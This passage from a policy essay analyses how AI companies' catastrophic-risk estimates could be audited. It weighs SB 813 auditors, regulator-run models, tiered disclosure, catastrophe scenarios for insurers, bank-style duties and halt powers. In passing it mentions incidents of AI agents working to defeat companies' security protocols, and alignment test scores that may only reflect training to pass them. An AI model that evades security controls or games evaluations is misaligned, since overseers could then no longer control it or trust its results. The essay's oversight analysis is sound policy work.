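CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly rely on evaluators who audit AI systems for the companies that build them. California's SB 813 now gives such auditors an official status as "independent verification organizations", and a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These auditors must show that they can assess AI risks and identify the metrics and methods behind an assessment. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, as long as no payment depends on the result.

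The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors, and those that do can switch auditors for the next audit. A strict auditor may therefore lose customers, even though its fee for each audit doesn't depend on what it finds. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards also counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers a reason to get audited, but also to look for a lenient auditor.

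A regulator could remove much of this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this on industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

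AI risk estimates are harder to audit than chimney emissions, because nobody can check the chance of a catastrophe by measuring it again. A recheck could only test the auditor's work, for example by having another auditor examine the same risk model. Randomly assigning auditors also achieves little if there are only four or five competent firms. In Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. He also says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Access to people is especially important for finding hidden assumptions, which may not be in any document.

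### A standard model run by the regulator

A regulator could also build its own risk model and have every company supply the inputs, such as test scores, user numbers and failure rates of safeguards. If this model gave a higher risk estimate than the company's own, the regulator would use the higher estimate, much as with the output floor for banks. Companies could still gain from supplying optimistic inputs, so someone would have to check them.

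No formula for catastrophic AI risk has enough support to serve as a floor. A public model would also become outdated quickly. If the risk doubles every six months and changing the model takes a year of consultation, the model's estimate will be too low by a factor of four when the change takes effect.

A simpler version doesn't require an agreed formula. The regulator could describe an invented AI system, with its test results and safeguards, and ask every company to estimate its risk, as the Basel Committee did with hypothetical loans. Since every company would assess the same system, any differences between their estimates would come from their methods and assumptions. If one company estimated 0.01% and another 1%, the regulator would know to question both about how they reached their estimates, even if it couldn't tell which was right.

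### Disclosure in tiers

Jackson and colleagues call for transparent, tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of information. Under one possible arrangement, the public would see the estimate, its conditions and its main assumptions. Auditors would also see the inputs and the calculation, and only the supervisor would see details of attacks and trade secrets. Companies would then find it harder to justify redacting whole sections.

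The company usually decides which assumptions to keep confidential, and it can easily label an embarrassing one sensitive. An assumption that only three people may read also gets little criticism. SB 813 partly addresses this problem for the reports that designated auditors file with the state. An auditor that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A regulator could also treat structural assumptions as public by default. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a risk model treats three steps as independent, even if the details of those steps have to stay secret.

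### Insurers who price hypothetical catastrophes

Insurers assess risks for a living and lose their own money when they get one wrong. According to LawAI, they act as private regulators because safer customers let them charge lower premiums and reduce their own losses. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore argues for mandatory liability insurance instead of auditors that developers choose.

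The incentive applies only to losses up to the insurer's maximum liability. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, a catastrophe that costs $100 billion is no worse for the insurer than one that costs $1 billion. The premium therefore gives little information about the most extreme losses, which matter most here. Insurers are also wary of offering much higher limits. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an industry speaker who said insurers lack the balance sheets for catastrophic cyber risk and would need a government backstop.

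Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that insurers estimate the losses from imagined AI catastrophes. Their example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which the US government set up after the attacks of September 2001. Once a year, the Treasury Department describes an attack and asks each insurer to estimate its losses and how those losses would be split between the insurer, its customers and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings it affects.

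All but small insurers have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90% respond. A statistical agent collects the answers and passes them to the Treasury in anonymous, combined form. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses. The insurance program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

These figures are losses given that the attack happens, or E[L | E] in the notation used at the start, so they don't include the probability of the attack. If an event that costs $240 billion has a yearly probability of one in 1,000, the expected loss is $240 million a year, and at one in 100 it is $2.4 billion. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and other co-authors, proposes that underwriters estimate the probabilities too. The scenario writers would be independent of the underwriters, so that the people who imagine a disaster don't also decide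 how likely it is. Repeating the exercise identifies and prices events that nobody had previously imagined.

This addresses the completeness problem more directly than any other design here. But insurers have no data on AI catastrophes either, and their answers could rest on the same few sources. Carpenter and colleagues mention that the analytics firm Moody's is developing a commercial tool for assigning losses to the program's categories. If most insurers buy it, their 700 answers may reflect a single opinion. Terrorism insurers have a reason to understand their exposure because they have to pay if an attack happens, but an insurer that excludes AI catastrophes from its policies would lose nothing by answering carelessly. A company's insured losses also leave out much of what people fear from AI, such as the deaths of uninsured people.

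Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be far larger than a terrorist attack and could set off further catastrophes, but argue that the only way to find out whether the method works is to try it. Since trying it costs so little, they are probably right. The results would be most useful for estimating the severity of cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, where insurers already pay claims, and least useful for scenarios in which AI escapes human control.

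### Duties that could carry over from banks

All of these designs require the company to keep records that an outsider can examine. Bank guidance suggests an order for creating those records, because each step depends on the one before. The table separates what others have proposed for AI from what is only inferred from banking.

| Duty | What an AI company would do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a register | List every estimate or verbal rating that supports a decision about an AI model, including one-off calculations | Inferred from bank inventories |
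| Rank by the decision at stake | Examine most closely the figures that could permit a release or remove a safeguard, however simple they are | Inferred from the "materiality" test in SR 26-2, without its exclusion of simple arithmetic |
| Log the assumptions | Record each assumption with its evidence and the company's confidence in it | Proposed for AI by Jackson and colleagues; the owner, trigger and expiry date are additions |
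| Accept independent challenge | Let outsiders question the builders, and answer their objections in writing | The House of Commons committee and California's governor want independent verification of safety; applying it to the risk model is an inference |
| Add a margin or stop | Meet a stricter limit, or halt, while a serious objection is unresolved | Both want a public power to halt; a margin set by the regulator is inferred from bank capital rules |

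Ranking assumptions by their effect on the decision matters because the most important one may be very simple, such as the assumption that Anthropic's filter for biological weapons was on. A log entry stating this would have needed evidence from every platform, and anyone looking for that evidence would have found none for the contractor platforms.

A margin could work like the multiplier on banks' capital requirements. Suppose the limit is a yearly risk of 0.1% and a company estimates 0.04%. If the regulator multiplies unreviewed estimates by three, the figure becomes 0.12% and the company can't go ahead. If an independent review lowers the multiplier to two, the figure falls to 0.08% and the company can go ahead, so it has a reason to want the review. But it also has a reason to report 0.03%, which would pass even when tripled, so the margin works only if someone checks the estimate. The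 multiplier of three is arbitrary too. A wrong assumption about common causes can raise a risk several hundredfold, as the example of the three safeguards showed, which is more than any practical multiplier could cover.

A company that exceeds the limit would have to add safeguards, restrict access or wait. If the objection is serious enough, the regulator needs to be able to stop the AI model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises SB 53 for giving officials no emergency powers. California may add them. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September after incidents in which AI agents worked to defeat companies' security protocols, led to recommendations that the state published on 18 November. The recommendations, which are not yet law, are summarised in the Governor of California's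 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

A regulator's power to halt an AI model does little once a company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because anyone can keep a copy. For such releases, regulators have to challenge the risk estimate before the weights are published.

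### Is it too early to audit?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the system to do well on them. Companies' public claims about this risk are also too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists without a stake in the industry could join the debate, and readers could judge whether the investigators were any good.

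The objection is right about certification, because no auditor can confirm that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below 0.1%. A certificate saying so might give false assurance, as AAA ratings did for mortgage securities. But auditors can find many faults in a risk model without settled science. They can notice that a total is lower than one of its parts, that a whole conclusion rests on a survey of 16 employees, or that nobody has checked whether a safeguard is running. METR and Mowshowitz found faults like the first two in Anthropic's reports using ordinary care and arithmetic.

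So an early audit would be useful mainly for listing which assumptions the auditor tested, which failed and which nobody can test yet. The last group may be the longest for loss of control and much shorter for cyberattacks, where some data exist. A compulsory log would also help with Cotra's complaint about vagueness, since a company has to make a claim fairly precise before it can record the evidence for it. The two approaches conflict over secrecy. Other companies can't learn from evidence that only a supervisor sees, so a regulator that follows Cotra would put as much as possible in the public tier.

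### One model for everyone

Another worry is that if the regulator prescribes a single risk model, every company will share any mistake in it. Whether that is worse than companies making separate mistakes depends on the harm. Suppose there are five companies, and any risk model has a 10% chance of missing a certain danger.

| Outcome | Five independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one company misses the danger | 41% | 10% |
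| All five companies miss it | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| Average number of companies that miss it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this example, the shared model is safer if one careless release is enough for a catastrophe, as it might be when an AI helps someone make a virus. The shared model is far more dangerous if society can cope with one failure but not with five at once, as with a wave of cyberattacks. The example is somewhat too favorable to both approaches, because separate companies' models would share many errors, and a model written by a committee could easily be worse than the best company's own.

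If everyone uses the same model, its errors are also harder to notice, because there are no conflicting results from other models to prompt questions. Companies would also learn which inputs change the official result and focus on those, as Danielsson's argument about risk models in regulation implies.

A standard model is therefore better used as a second check. If a company must satisfy both its own model and the regulator's, and half of each model's misses have a common cause, the chance of missing the danger falls from 10% to about 5%. The regulator can lower that chance further by changing its model's structure from time to time and by not telling companies exactly how the model weighs their inputs. False alarms will be more common, however, because either model alone can hold up a safe release.
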